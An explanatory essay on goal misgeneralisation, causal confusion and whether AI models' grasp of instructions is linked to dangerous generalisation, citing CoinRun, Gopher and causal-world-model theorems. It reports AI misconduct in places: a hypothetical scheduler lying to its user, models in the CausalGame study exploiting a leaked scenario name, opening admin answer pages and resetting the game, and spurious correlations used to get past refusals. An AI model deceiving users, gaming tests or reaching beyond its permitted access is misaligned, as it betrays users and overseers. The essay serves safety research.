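# Whether understanding human instructions and generalising dangerously are linked in capable AI models

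## Understanding an instruction, acting on it and generalising from it

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. One open question in the field is whether a capable model's ability to work out what people mean by an instruction grows together with its ability to pursue a wrong goal effectively in circumstances that training never covered. There is a simple argument that it does. A model that represents the world accurately, including how causes produce effects, should be better both at working out what people mean and at reaching any goal it has, even a wrong one. If so, work that makes AI systems more responsive to human wishes may also make their failures more dangerous. Judging the argument requires some account of how a model acquires its behaviour.

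### What training leaves open

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Developers feed it examples, score its outputs and let an algorithm adjust the weights to improve the score, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The general-purpose models behind chatbots are trained in two main stages, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. In post-training, they refine it with further chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that the trainers want and penalises others.

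Out of all this adjustment come features. A feature is a property of the input or the world that a model represents and uses. The early layers of an image model may detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges and shapes into something that responds to faces. Developers do not pick these features. The algorithm keeps whatever improves the score, which need not be what the developers had in mind. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, recall an image classifier for telling wolves from huskies, whose makers deliberately used only pictures of wolves in snow. The classifier went by the snow and disregarded the animal. Snow was a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but fails when circumstances change. (The wider error of mistaking a correlation for a cause, or one cause for another, goes by the name of causal confusion.)

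Training data alone cannot settle what a model will do after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets later. For example, an image classifier trained on wolves in snow and huskies on grass may later meet a husky in snow. The training score depends only on how the model handles the training examples, and two settings of the weights may do equally well on those but behave differently elsewhere. Which setting training produces depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others, and on accidents such as the random initial weights.

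Shah and colleagues give a toy example in which an assistant books flights for a user called Alice. It assumes that she judges a flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. Both times in the training data, she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be a night flight. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 also reproduce both choices, because the penalty for stops is enough to settle them. But those weights describe someone who likes expensive night flights. The assistant then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 8. Under Alice's true weights, they score −4 and −11. Under the learned weights, they score 4 and 10, so the assistant books the one she would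 like less. The training data contained no mistakes, and more training on the same two choices would not correct the weights.

### Competence, understanding and action

The flight assistant misunderstood what Alice wanted. A system may also understand what a person wants and do something else. Describing this second case requires separating three properties. Competence is the ability to get results, such as finding the restaurant, booking the table or writing the program. Understanding an instruction means being able to predict correctly what the person who gave it would and would not count as carrying it out. Understanding in this sense does not require consciousness or inner experience, and in principle one can test for it by asking the model which outcomes the person would accept. The third property is acting on that understanding, which means choosing an outcome because the person would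 count it as what they asked for.

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned its job before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice usually met her friends in restaurants. The goals "arrange meetings where Alice prefers" and "arrange meetings in restaurants" fitted that period equally well, and the scheduler learned the second. During the pandemic, Alice asks it to arrange a meeting with Bob, and it proposes a noodle restaurant. When she asks for a video call instead, it reminds her how much she has missed the curry there. She says she would rather not fall ill, but she gives in after it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

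The scheduler is competent, since it can find tables and win arguments. It also understands the request, because it can predict that Alice would not count a restaurant booking as what she asked for. That knowledge affects its behaviour, as its lie is aimed at the exact objection she raised. But it has no tendency to use the knowledge for her purpose. Because the story is invented, it establishes only that this combination is coherent and cannot show how often it occurs in real systems.

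A milder case from the same paper did occur, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6", in which it had to ask the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The prompt also told the model to give the answer once it knew the value of every variable. When given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied that it was 6. Gopher could easily do the arithmetic. It is harder to say whether it understood the instruction, because the experiment recorded what the model wrote and did not separately test what it could predict about the user's wishes. A model that misunderstood the instruction would produce the same output as one that understood it but followed the pattern of the examples anyway.

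### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration involves no instruction in words. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents (programs that choose actions) cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts on the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which are fatal to touch, to reach a single coin on the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

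In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then placed it at random elsewhere in the level, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

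In training, every level put the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward and the feedback favoured neither. The levels were otherwise very varied. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, trained its agent on 100,000 of them for 200 million time steps. This variety taught the agent to survive unfamiliar terrain but could not teach it which of the two goals was intended.

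Several checks count against the possibility that the agent was trying to reach the coin but was bad at it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it picked up coins by bumping into them. The agent in *CoinRun* scored only 3.63% above a crude baseline that just moves right, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain that margin. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so a weak tendency to seek the coin can't be ruled out.

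They also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall that the coin had always been next to. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

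Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and Shah and colleagues found that scattering it over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But developers have to know which situation to add to training, and the scheduler's developers would have had to think of a pandemic.

### Simple failure and harmful obedience

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent under distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. In goal misspecification, by contrast, the developers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can suffer from both. Langosco and colleagues first called goal misgeneralisation an objective robustness failure, then adopted Shah and colleagues' name for it. Shah and colleagues'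 paper and the conference version of Langosco and colleagues' paper both appeared in 2022. People had discussed the worry informally since at least 2016, but these two papers gave it a definition and its first experiments. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. To count as goal misgeneralisation, a failure must also come from a system capable of the intended task, since otherwise it is plain inability.

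Another of their agents shows how different plain inability looks. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert companion. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of capability generalisation, because the agent did not stay competent under the shift. When they instead replaced the expert with a companion that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as ever but followed the companion into one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. It did worse than an agent acting at random. Its capability had generalised but its alignment had not, because it did not continue to pursue what people intended under distribution shift.

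Langosco and colleagues quantified this contrast by calculating whether a recorded path was more probable if a goal-seeker produced it or if a fixed, purposeless mechanism did. In a small grid world, they found a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of an agent that had lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings. The distinction may also be less clear outside the laboratory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal will often make a system visibly bad at its job, and companies are unlikely to deploy such a system.

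Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish misuse, where a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, from misalignment, where the system knowingly does what the developer did not intend, and from mistakes, where it does not realise that harm will follow. A model that helps a hacker attack a power grid may fully understand the instruction and follow it faithfully. Better obedience makes this danger worse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason.

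Some real cases are hard to classify. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, obeyed and gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the model had learned to give informative answers regardless of harm, which would be goal misgeneralisation. They also conceded that the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first. If the raters rewarded such answers in training, the feedback itself was at fault.

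Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that goal misgeneralisation can arise even when the feedback is sound, if the situations that would reveal it are rare enough in training. Call a situation telling if an agent that pursues the substitute goal in it can lose more than some amount C of true reward. Let α be the share of telling situations in training and β their larger share after deployment, with total reward always between 0 and 1, and suppose that training stops within ε of the best possible average. An agent that ignores the true goal loses at most 1 in each telling situation, and so at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can accept this agent as nearly optimal, and after deployment it can fall short by more than βC. The theorem does not give a probability for this outcome. The researchers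 also proved that a different training objective avoids the problem, provided that developers can generate the telling situations and reward the agent correctly in them. This objective pits the agent against an adversary that keeps choosing the situations in which the agent falls furthest short. In their experiments, agents trained with methods of this kind still misgeneralised sometimes, but less often than agents trained in the ordinary way.

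### Four claims about a link

Neither CoinRun nor the theorem involves understanding. They show that competence and the intended goal can part company, which leaves open whether a better grasp of what people mean would help, hurt or make no difference. Someone who asserts a link between understanding and dangerous generalisation could mean any of four things:

1. Common cause: better features, and better knowledge of causes, improve both a model's understanding of instructions and its pursuit of whatever goal it has.
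2. Precondition: some dangerous behaviour is possible only for a model that understands what people want.
3. Direct effect: understanding itself makes dangerous generalisation more likely.
4. Research spillover: research that improves models' understanding also adds to their capability.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains a clear version of the common-cause claim. An agent might plan with two learned components, one that predicts which state of the world will follow from an action and one that scores the predicted states. Improving the predictor reduces blunders, but if the scoring is systematically biased, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. People are part of the world, so a good predictor will also predict what they would say and accept. The scores themselves need not get worse. The claim is about how well a model pursues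 its goal, and it could be true even if understanding had no influence on which goal that is.

Understanding what people want is a precondition for some dangerous behaviour, and deception is the natural example. As Shah and colleagues observed, a model has no reason to hide its conduct from its overseers unless it can predict that they would object. Not all dangerous behaviour has this precondition, since the CoinRun agent ran past the coin with no idea what its trainers wanted. The claim also implies nothing about how often models deceive, because every capable model might have the knowledge that deception requires while hardly any deceived anyone.

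The stronger, direct-effect claim implies that of two equally competent models, the one with the better understanding would go wrong more often. That could hold even if no dangerous behaviour strictly required understanding, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer although non-smokers get it too. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, suspect something similar: as language models become more capable, differences between training tasks and real ones should become more salient to them, and their behaviour outside training harder to control. The researchers built a small model that mixed two patterns of behaviour, one answering questions labelled A and refusing those labelled B, the other doing the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy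 on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The experiment establishes a mechanism but doesn't test the direct-effect claim, because the researchers planted both patterns themselves and recognising a label is far from understanding a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the evidence mixed on whether goal misgeneralisation becomes easier or harder to address as systems grow more capable. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses another danger, emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many areas after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

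Research spillover concerns what laboratories produce, so it could occur even if the two abilities were unrelated inside any finished model. A method for helping models interpret unfamiliar requests might also be useful for other tasks. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French as well, so training intended to make a model follow its users' instructions also widened what users could do with it. But a method that only got a model to apply understanding it already had might add very little capability. The spillover claim would be false for such a method, even if better features improve everything a model does.

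## How mistaken features and causes spoil both competence and obedience

The common-cause claim holds that accurate features and causal knowledge improve both a model's understanding of instructions and its pursuit of goals. If so, mistaken ones should damage both. In 2022, the researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that the usual way of training large models leaves them with such mistakes, and doubted that scaling to larger models and more data would remove the mistakes. Their first example was the image generator DALL-E 2. When asked to draw a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, it made the sign red in eight of ten pictures. Stop signs in its training pictures were probably almost all red, so the model may have learned redness as part of what a stop sign is.

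A critic offered a more mundane explanation. DALL-E 2 relied on a component that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and in training this component mostly had to reject captions unrelated to the picture. It rarely had to distinguish which of two objects was green, and a small change in its training would probably have fixed the fault. The pictures don't show which explanation is right, but Kirk and Krueger's main argument is statistical and does not depend on them.

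### Learning from fixed data when a cause is missing

Researchers call the usual training method empirical risk minimisation because it tries to minimise the average error on a fixed data set. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Throughout this process the model learns only from observed data, not from the results of its own actions in the world.

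Suppose that the data record who wears shorts and who buys ice cream, but not the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it is not. Since the model can't see the sun, the best it can do for people in shorts is to learn an average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of day is:

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × P(sunny) + 0.25 × P(not sunny)

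If 80% of days are sunny, this comes to 0.72 + 0.05, or 77%. If 20% are sunny, it comes to 0.18 + 0.20, or 38%. (Strictly, the weights should be the shares of sunny and dull days among the days on which people wear shorts, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

A model trained in the sunny town will therefore predict badly in the dull one. Training on equal amounts of data from both towns does not solve the problem, because the model then learns 57.5%, which is wrong by almost 20 percentage points in each. Collecting more data in the same proportions only makes the wrong figure more precise. Labelling the data by town would help, because the model could then learn a separate figure for each.

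But we can't tell from these figures whether giving someone shorts would sell ice cream, because they describe people who chose to wear shorts, often because it was hot. Handing out shorts doesn't change the weather, and a person who has just put them on may be slightly cooler and want ice cream less. Statisticians write P(ice cream | do(shorts)) for the probability of a sale when somebody intervenes to put the shorts on. A model needs this quantity if its job is to increase sales, but not if it only forecasts them and the climate stays the same.

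One objection was that a neural network might infer the missing variable without help, as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he could not see. Kirk and Krueger answered that a network could guess at such a variable, but that only labels or interventions could confirm the guess, and that Mendel had also needed to intervene. Their answer is a little too strong. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that observation alone is enough to determine the causal structure in a few cases, although generally it is not.

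### From predicting to acting

Developers train models on fixed data and then let them act, and every action can create a situation the data did not cover. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* applies this point to language models, which learn to predict static internet text but later interact with users and so need to foresee the consequences of what they do.

Kirk and Krueger identified three consequences of this confusion. The most obvious is incompetence under distribution shift. A sales assistant that hands out shorts, for example, will not increase ice cream sales. If the confusion concerns the goal itself, the result may be goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun. Finally, the model may gain reward through parts of the world that its designers did not mean it to influence. A news recommender that is supposed to serve its readers' tastes might raise its score by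 changing those tastes. This third consequence is the least closely connected to confusion, because the recommender has found a real cause of higher scores, and one with a better causal model could use it more deliberately.

They also predicted that a model's competence and generality could increase sharply if it suddenly stopped being confused during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), because its skills would work in many more situations. If the model still had a wrong goal, it would also pursue that goal more effectively, as the common-cause claim implies.

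Scaling enthusiasts expected large models to become highly competent, understand human concepts and reason with them. Kirk and Krueger thought confusion was likely to prevent reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent understanding them, and less likely still to prevent competence. This was partly because many powerful abilities might not need proper causal understanding. A model can get results with any feature that works in the conditions it meets, whereas reasoning with a human concept requires a feature that still matches the concept when conditions change. For example, an assistant could book thousands of satisfactory meetings using "restaurant" as a stand-in for "where Alice prefers". Kirk and Krueger classed competence and understanding as capabilities and reasoning with human concepts as alignment, so they expected confusion to harm alignment more than capabilities.

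### Replies to the argument

One reply was that text itself teaches causal reasoning. The internet is full of explanations of why correlation is not causation, and of particular causal facts, such as that the moon causes the tides. A model has to learn some of this to predict the text. Most people who know science also learned it from books. Others answered that children experiment for years before they can read, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, and that their reading builds on this experience.

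Lampinen and colleagues tested the reply directly. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others, and rearranged the influences in every episode. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as high as possible. An agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than rules based on correlation.

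Passive training can therefore teach a model how to find causes, but the agent still had to experiment when it met a new system. Lampinen and colleagues also found that verbal explanations could help an agent learn the real cause even when its training data were completely confounded, meaning that nothing else in the data separated that cause from the features correlated with it. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could extend experimental strategies to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations. These results undermine the claim that learning from fixed data must leave a model causally confused. They do not imply that a model has already learned which of the correlations it has absorbed are causal. Kirk and Krueger had conceded that models would learn to talk about causes, but doubted that this knowledge would shape a model's internal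 reasoning.

Another reply is that as models get better at compressing data, they should drop shallow patterns and keep the real causal structure. A network with a limited number of weights has to summarise an enormous amount of text. The belief that shorts cause ice cream sales explains very little of that text, while the sun explains shorts, ice cream, sunscreen and much else. However, a model with enough capacity can keep both patterns, and both are useful because shorts really do help to predict ice cream sales when the weather is unknown. Which of the two guides its actions would then depend on later training. Some research on image models suggests that retraining only the last layer can be enough to make a network rely on the right features, because it had already learned them. Kirk and Krueger regarded how well fine-tuning can correct such errors as the most important and most uncertain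 point in the dispute. They feared that more training of the same kind would replace old spurious correlations with new ones.

A third group of critics saw causal confusion as a capability problem that ordinary research would solve, since every developer wants models that work in new conditions. Kirk and Krueger replied that developers might concentrate on the many profitable abilities that do not require causal understanding, and that a real solution might change models so much that alignment research on today's models would no longer apply. But they largely agreed with their critics about the most advanced systems, because they thought an AI deserving the name of superintelligence would, almost by definition, not be causally confused. If so, confusion is mainly a danger in less capable models, and any failure of a superintelligent model to do what people want would need a different explanation.

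### Causal confusion in current models

The best evidence that scale helps comes from video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) first built a toy driving problem with a well-known trap. A driver brakes whenever there is an obstacle ahead, and obstacles stay in view for several moments, so a lit brake light is a good sign that the driver is about to brake again. A network that imitates the driver may learn to brake because the light is on. They measured how much more likely the network was to brake when there was an obstacle and no light than when there was a light and no obstacle. Networks with more layers learned more quickly to respond to the obstacle. The network with no hidden layers made no progress, although it could in principle have represented the right rule.

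They then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate people playing 3D games, using about 7,000 hours of play. The risk was that a model would rely on the player's recent key presses, which predict the next one well, instead of on the screen. To measure reliance on the screen, they replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and checked how much the model's predictions changed. Larger models and larger data sets generally led to greater reliance on the screen, except with the smallest amount of data. This is a rough measure of causal understanding, since a model that relied on an irrelevant detail of the picture would also score well.

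The toy problem was also a favourable case. The cause was visible and predicted braking perfectly, while the brake light was wrong whenever an obstacle appeared or went away, so minimising error favoured the cause. *CAT* (2025) describes a harder test, in which language models estimated cancer risk from a list of factors. Some factors determined the risk, and others merely rose and fell in proportion to them. Once the test data broke this proportion, performance in most settings fell to less than half its former level, and larger models did not solve the problem. Training the models to pay more attention to the words for the real causes helped to some extent. Scale seems to reduce confusion when the data contain enough information to distinguish causes from factors that merely vary with them, and to do little otherwise.

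High scores on tests of causal reasoning are weaker evidence of that ability than they look. CLADDER, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions that describe a causal structure, give probabilities and ask, for example, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Recent models regularly exceed 90% accuracy. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that some types of question can nearly always be answered correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple statistical method that does not understand language, reached 87% using superficial features of the questions. When the researchers deleted the description of the causal structure, without which the questions have no definite answer, the accuracy of five leading models fell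 by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The likely explanation is that the models saw CLADDER questions during training and learned the patterns in how they are generated. Four smaller models that had probably never seen such questions scored between 52% and 64%, and all of them scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Clarke and colleagues also report that models with high CLADDER scores did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a newer test with a similar design. The models may still be capable of causal reasoning, but the rise in CLADDER scores since 2023 is poor evidence that scale has eliminated confusion.

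In *CausalGame* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues asked 30 language models to design drones that would survive missions. The models could run their own experiments on 200 drones before the final test. In one set of scenarios, a working antenna emitted signals that helped the enemy find the drone. Bad weather destroyed many antennas, and the drones that lost theirs were more likely to return. The models saw only the survivors, most of which had damaged antennas, so strengthening the antenna looked like the obvious improvement, but it made the drones less likely to survive.

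Across 14 scenarios, the best model's designs survived 68.0% of the time, when 78% to 85% was achievable. The unchanged starting design survived 49% of the time. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for identifying the causal mechanism, and giving the models more computation for reasoning did not consistently help. Stronger models came out later in 2026, so these scores are not a limit on what AI can do. Identifying the mechanism seemed to help designs hold up in the final test. Among designs that had survived 75% to 85% of the time during the experiments, those from sessions that identified the mechanism did 3 percentage points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

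The same models were good at discovering how the test worked. In early runs, the software that connected them to the game revealed the name of the hidden scenario, and 13 models repeated the name in 20% to 62% of their final reports. The stronger models generally did so more often. Seeing the name raised survival by 18.5 percentage points on average, and Chen and colleagues later removed the leak. One model with broader access to the software opened administrative pages that contained the answers, and in some sessions it tried to reset the game after a failed submission. These models found ways around the task without understanding why drones survived, so a model that fails at the intended task is not necessarily incapable of unintended ones.

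Relying on the wrong features can also weaken a model's safety training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models link sentence structures with the subject areas where they happened to appear in the training data, and that users can exploit this to get past a model's refusals. The researchers did not test reasoning models. Such errors may be hard to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that spurious correlations undermine common methods of detecting false statements, which rely on a model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or its internal activity.

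### Learning what causes people's preferences

Several proposed remedies focus on human preferences. Many developers train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores the language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The standard version models the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x as σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward model is meant to capture what people would accept. If it learns the wrong features, the language model will get faulty feedback, and the resulting failure will be goal misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation.

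Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the two answers as a medical trial would treat a drug and a placebo, and ask when people's recorded choices reveal what caused them. One condition is that nothing unrecorded influences both the prompts people write and the answers they like. In practice this often fails. Doctors ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them, so a reward model with no information about who is asking may learn to favour jargon in general. The user's profession affects both the prompt and the preference, just as the sun affects both outcomes in the ice cream example. Another condition is that every combination of relevant features can occur in the data.

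The experiment testing the second condition used preferences that depended one quarter on an answer's truthfulness and three quarters on how well it followed instructions. When the two qualities were correlated at 0.6 in training, the reward model chose the preferred answer 67.8% of the time on new examples of the same kind, but only 59.7% of the time when the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The real data set behind the experiment has a correlation of 0.63. A reward model can therefore look sound on examples like its training data while failing to separate following instructions from telling the truth.

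Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then simulated labellers who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness and mostly wrote prompts to match. One of their reward models had an extra component that predicted the labeller's aim from the model's internal representation of the text, and training pushed the representation to make this prediction fail. The purpose was to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping what actually affected preferences. This model did best on prompts that didn't match the labeller's aim, especially when aims and prompts were closely linked. But when the link in training was perfect, all the models scored just under 55% on mismatched prompts, barely better than chance. The researchers conclude that changes to the model can't make up for missing data, and they recommend deliberately varying the features of prompts and answers when collecting preferences. In the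 simulation, the models also received each labeller's aim, which developers usually don't know.

Reward models often score answers higher just for being longer, and a related method has had some success in preventing this. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that separates the factors that cause a preference from those that merely accompany it. Its average score for answers to mathematical questions hardly changed with the length of the answer.

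In a contest on goal misgeneralisation, one researcher made the more ambitious proposal of applying causal representation learning to human preferences alone and leaving the rest of the system as an ordinary neural network. Causal representation learning tries to recover high-level causal variables from raw observations such as the pixels of an image. An agent with a causal model of what people want could notice that two features always occur together, ask for demonstrations in a situation designed to separate them and stay uncertain until it had an answer. In CoinRun, it would ask to see a level where the coin is not at the end. If two features always occurred together in training but later did not, a few new examples might be enough to correct the model.

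The proposer listed several weaknesses. Causal representation learning was immature and expensive, and no method can separate features that always occur together in the data. An agent that had learned people's preferences might not act on them. The work might also cause research spillover, speeding up capabilities more than it helped to make AI safe. A technique that can find the causes of human choices in raw data could probably find other causes too.

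## Why coping with new situations requires a causal model

Kirk and Krueger thought that a superintelligent system would, almost by definition, be free of causal confusion. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more precise version of this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Any agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a representation of what causes what. This holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training. They also proved that such a model is enough to find good actions for many goals besides the agent's own. Together, the two results are the strongest theoretical support for the common-cause claim, although they are more about competence than understanding.

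### Networks, interventions and regret

Imagine a forecaster that has to predict whether a bus will be on time. The bus is on time on 70% of days without snow and on 10% of days with snow, but the forecaster can't see the weather. (The bus is invented, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, use the same figures in an abstract example.)

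A causal Bayesian network represents this situation as a graph with an arrow from snow to lateness. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination:

P(snow, late) = P(snow) × P(late | snow)

The product P(late) × P(snow | late) gives the same number, so you cannot tell from records of snow and late buses alone which way the arrow points. The direction matters when somebody intervenes by setting a variable from outside. An intervention removes that variable's table from the product and leaves the other tables unchanged. If the company holds every bus at the depot for an hour, all the buses will be late, but snow will be no more common than before. A model with the arrow reversed would predict more snow.

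Richens and Everitt treat distribution shifts as interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or by moving an object a set distance. A mixture applies several such interventions with chosen probabilities. Moving the forecaster to a town where it snows on 80% of days is equivalent to setting the weather to snow with probability 0.8 and to no snow with probability 0.2. Some shifts, such as the arrival of a new variable, do not fit this description.

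A causal influence diagram adds to the network a decision, which the agent makes, and a utility, which is a numerical score for the outcome. It also records what the agent can observe when it decides. Here the decision is the forecast, and the utility is 1 if the forecast is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If it snows on 20% of days, the bus is on time 58% of the time and "on time" is the better forecast. In the snowy town the bus is on time only 22% of the time. A forecaster that kept forecasting "on time" there would score 0.22 on average, when the best possible average is 0.78, so its regret would be 0.56.

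### The three theorems

The main results assume that the decision task is unmediated, meaning that the agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects its utility. For example, forecasting that a bus will be late does not delay it. The results also assume that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, because an agent that can always give the same answer needs no model.

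By Theorem 1, if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices are enough to determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or through other variables. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely balanced numbers, such as when a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

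Theorem 2 extends the result to agents with some regret. Their choices determine an approximate causal model, and the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that anyone with the causal network can work out an optimal policy after a shift, for any utility whose direct causes are among the modelled variables. If the network is slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

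The theorems assume that the agent knows what has changed. An agent that doesn't know what has changed has a harder task, so it needs at least the same knowledge. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are at high risk without experimenting on them to find out what the treatment does. To judge well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post explaining the paper, gives the general intuition that an agent that keeps its utility high despite all kinds of disturbance must know what influences the utility, what influences those influences, and so on.

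### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof of Theorem 1 treats the agent as a black box and relies only on what it would do under a series of interventions. Suppose a researcher knows how the forecaster earns its score but not how often the bus is late. The researcher first tells the forecaster that there will be no snow, and it answers "on time". The researcher then finds an intervention that reverses the answer, such as forcing the bus to be late.

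The researcher then mixes the two. With probability q there is no snow and the bus runs normally, and with probability 1 − q somebody forces it to be late. If p is the unknown probability that the bus is on time without snow, the forecasts are right with these probabilities:

"On time": pq

"Late": (1 − p)q + (1 − q) = 1 − pq

An optimal forecaster changes its answer where the two are equal, at p = 1/(2q). By trying many values of q, the researcher finds that the forecaster switches at q = 5/7, or about 0.71, so p is 70%. The same procedure with snow imposed gives 10%. Since the two probabilities differ, snow must influence punctuality. The researcher has learned both the causal arrow and the probabilities without observing any buses.

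The bus example also shows why a small regret produces a small error in the estimate of p. A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch at 0.70, and the researcher would then estimate p as 0.714. Doubling the permitted regret would roughly double the error. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with two hidden variables, by recovering the causal networks from the agents' decisions.

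### One model for every goal

The causal network does not encode the utility that the agent was pursuing when it learned the network. Theorem 3 holds for any utility defined on the modelled variables, so an agent could use the same model to optimise a different objective without collecting more data. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence. Because the model can be reused in this way, the knowledge an agent needs to pursue the intended goal in new conditions would be equally useful for pursuing a wrong goal defined on the same variables.

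In an invented example, an agent sends each reader one of two messages about a product. With a plain message, 90% of readers end up correctly informed and 20% buy the product. With an alarming one, 40% end up correctly informed and 60% buy. An agent that cannot tell the messages apart chooses at random, while one with a correct model of their effects chooses whichever suits its goal.

| Agent | Readers correctly informed | Readers buying |
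|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the messages apart | 65% | 40% |
| Correct model, goal is to inform | 90% | 20% |
| Correct model, goal is to sell | 40% | 60% |

Suppose the company wants its readers to be well informed. If the agent shares this goal, the correct model raises the share of informed readers by 25 percentage points. If the agent's goal is to sell, the same model lowers that share by 25 points, and the company would have been better off with the ignorant agent. The harm arises because the two goals favour different messages. If the plain message had also sold more, the correct model would have helped the company whichever goal the agent had.

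This task is mediated because the message changes what readers believe and do. It illustrates the idea behind Theorem 3, but the theorems in the 2024 paper do not cover it.

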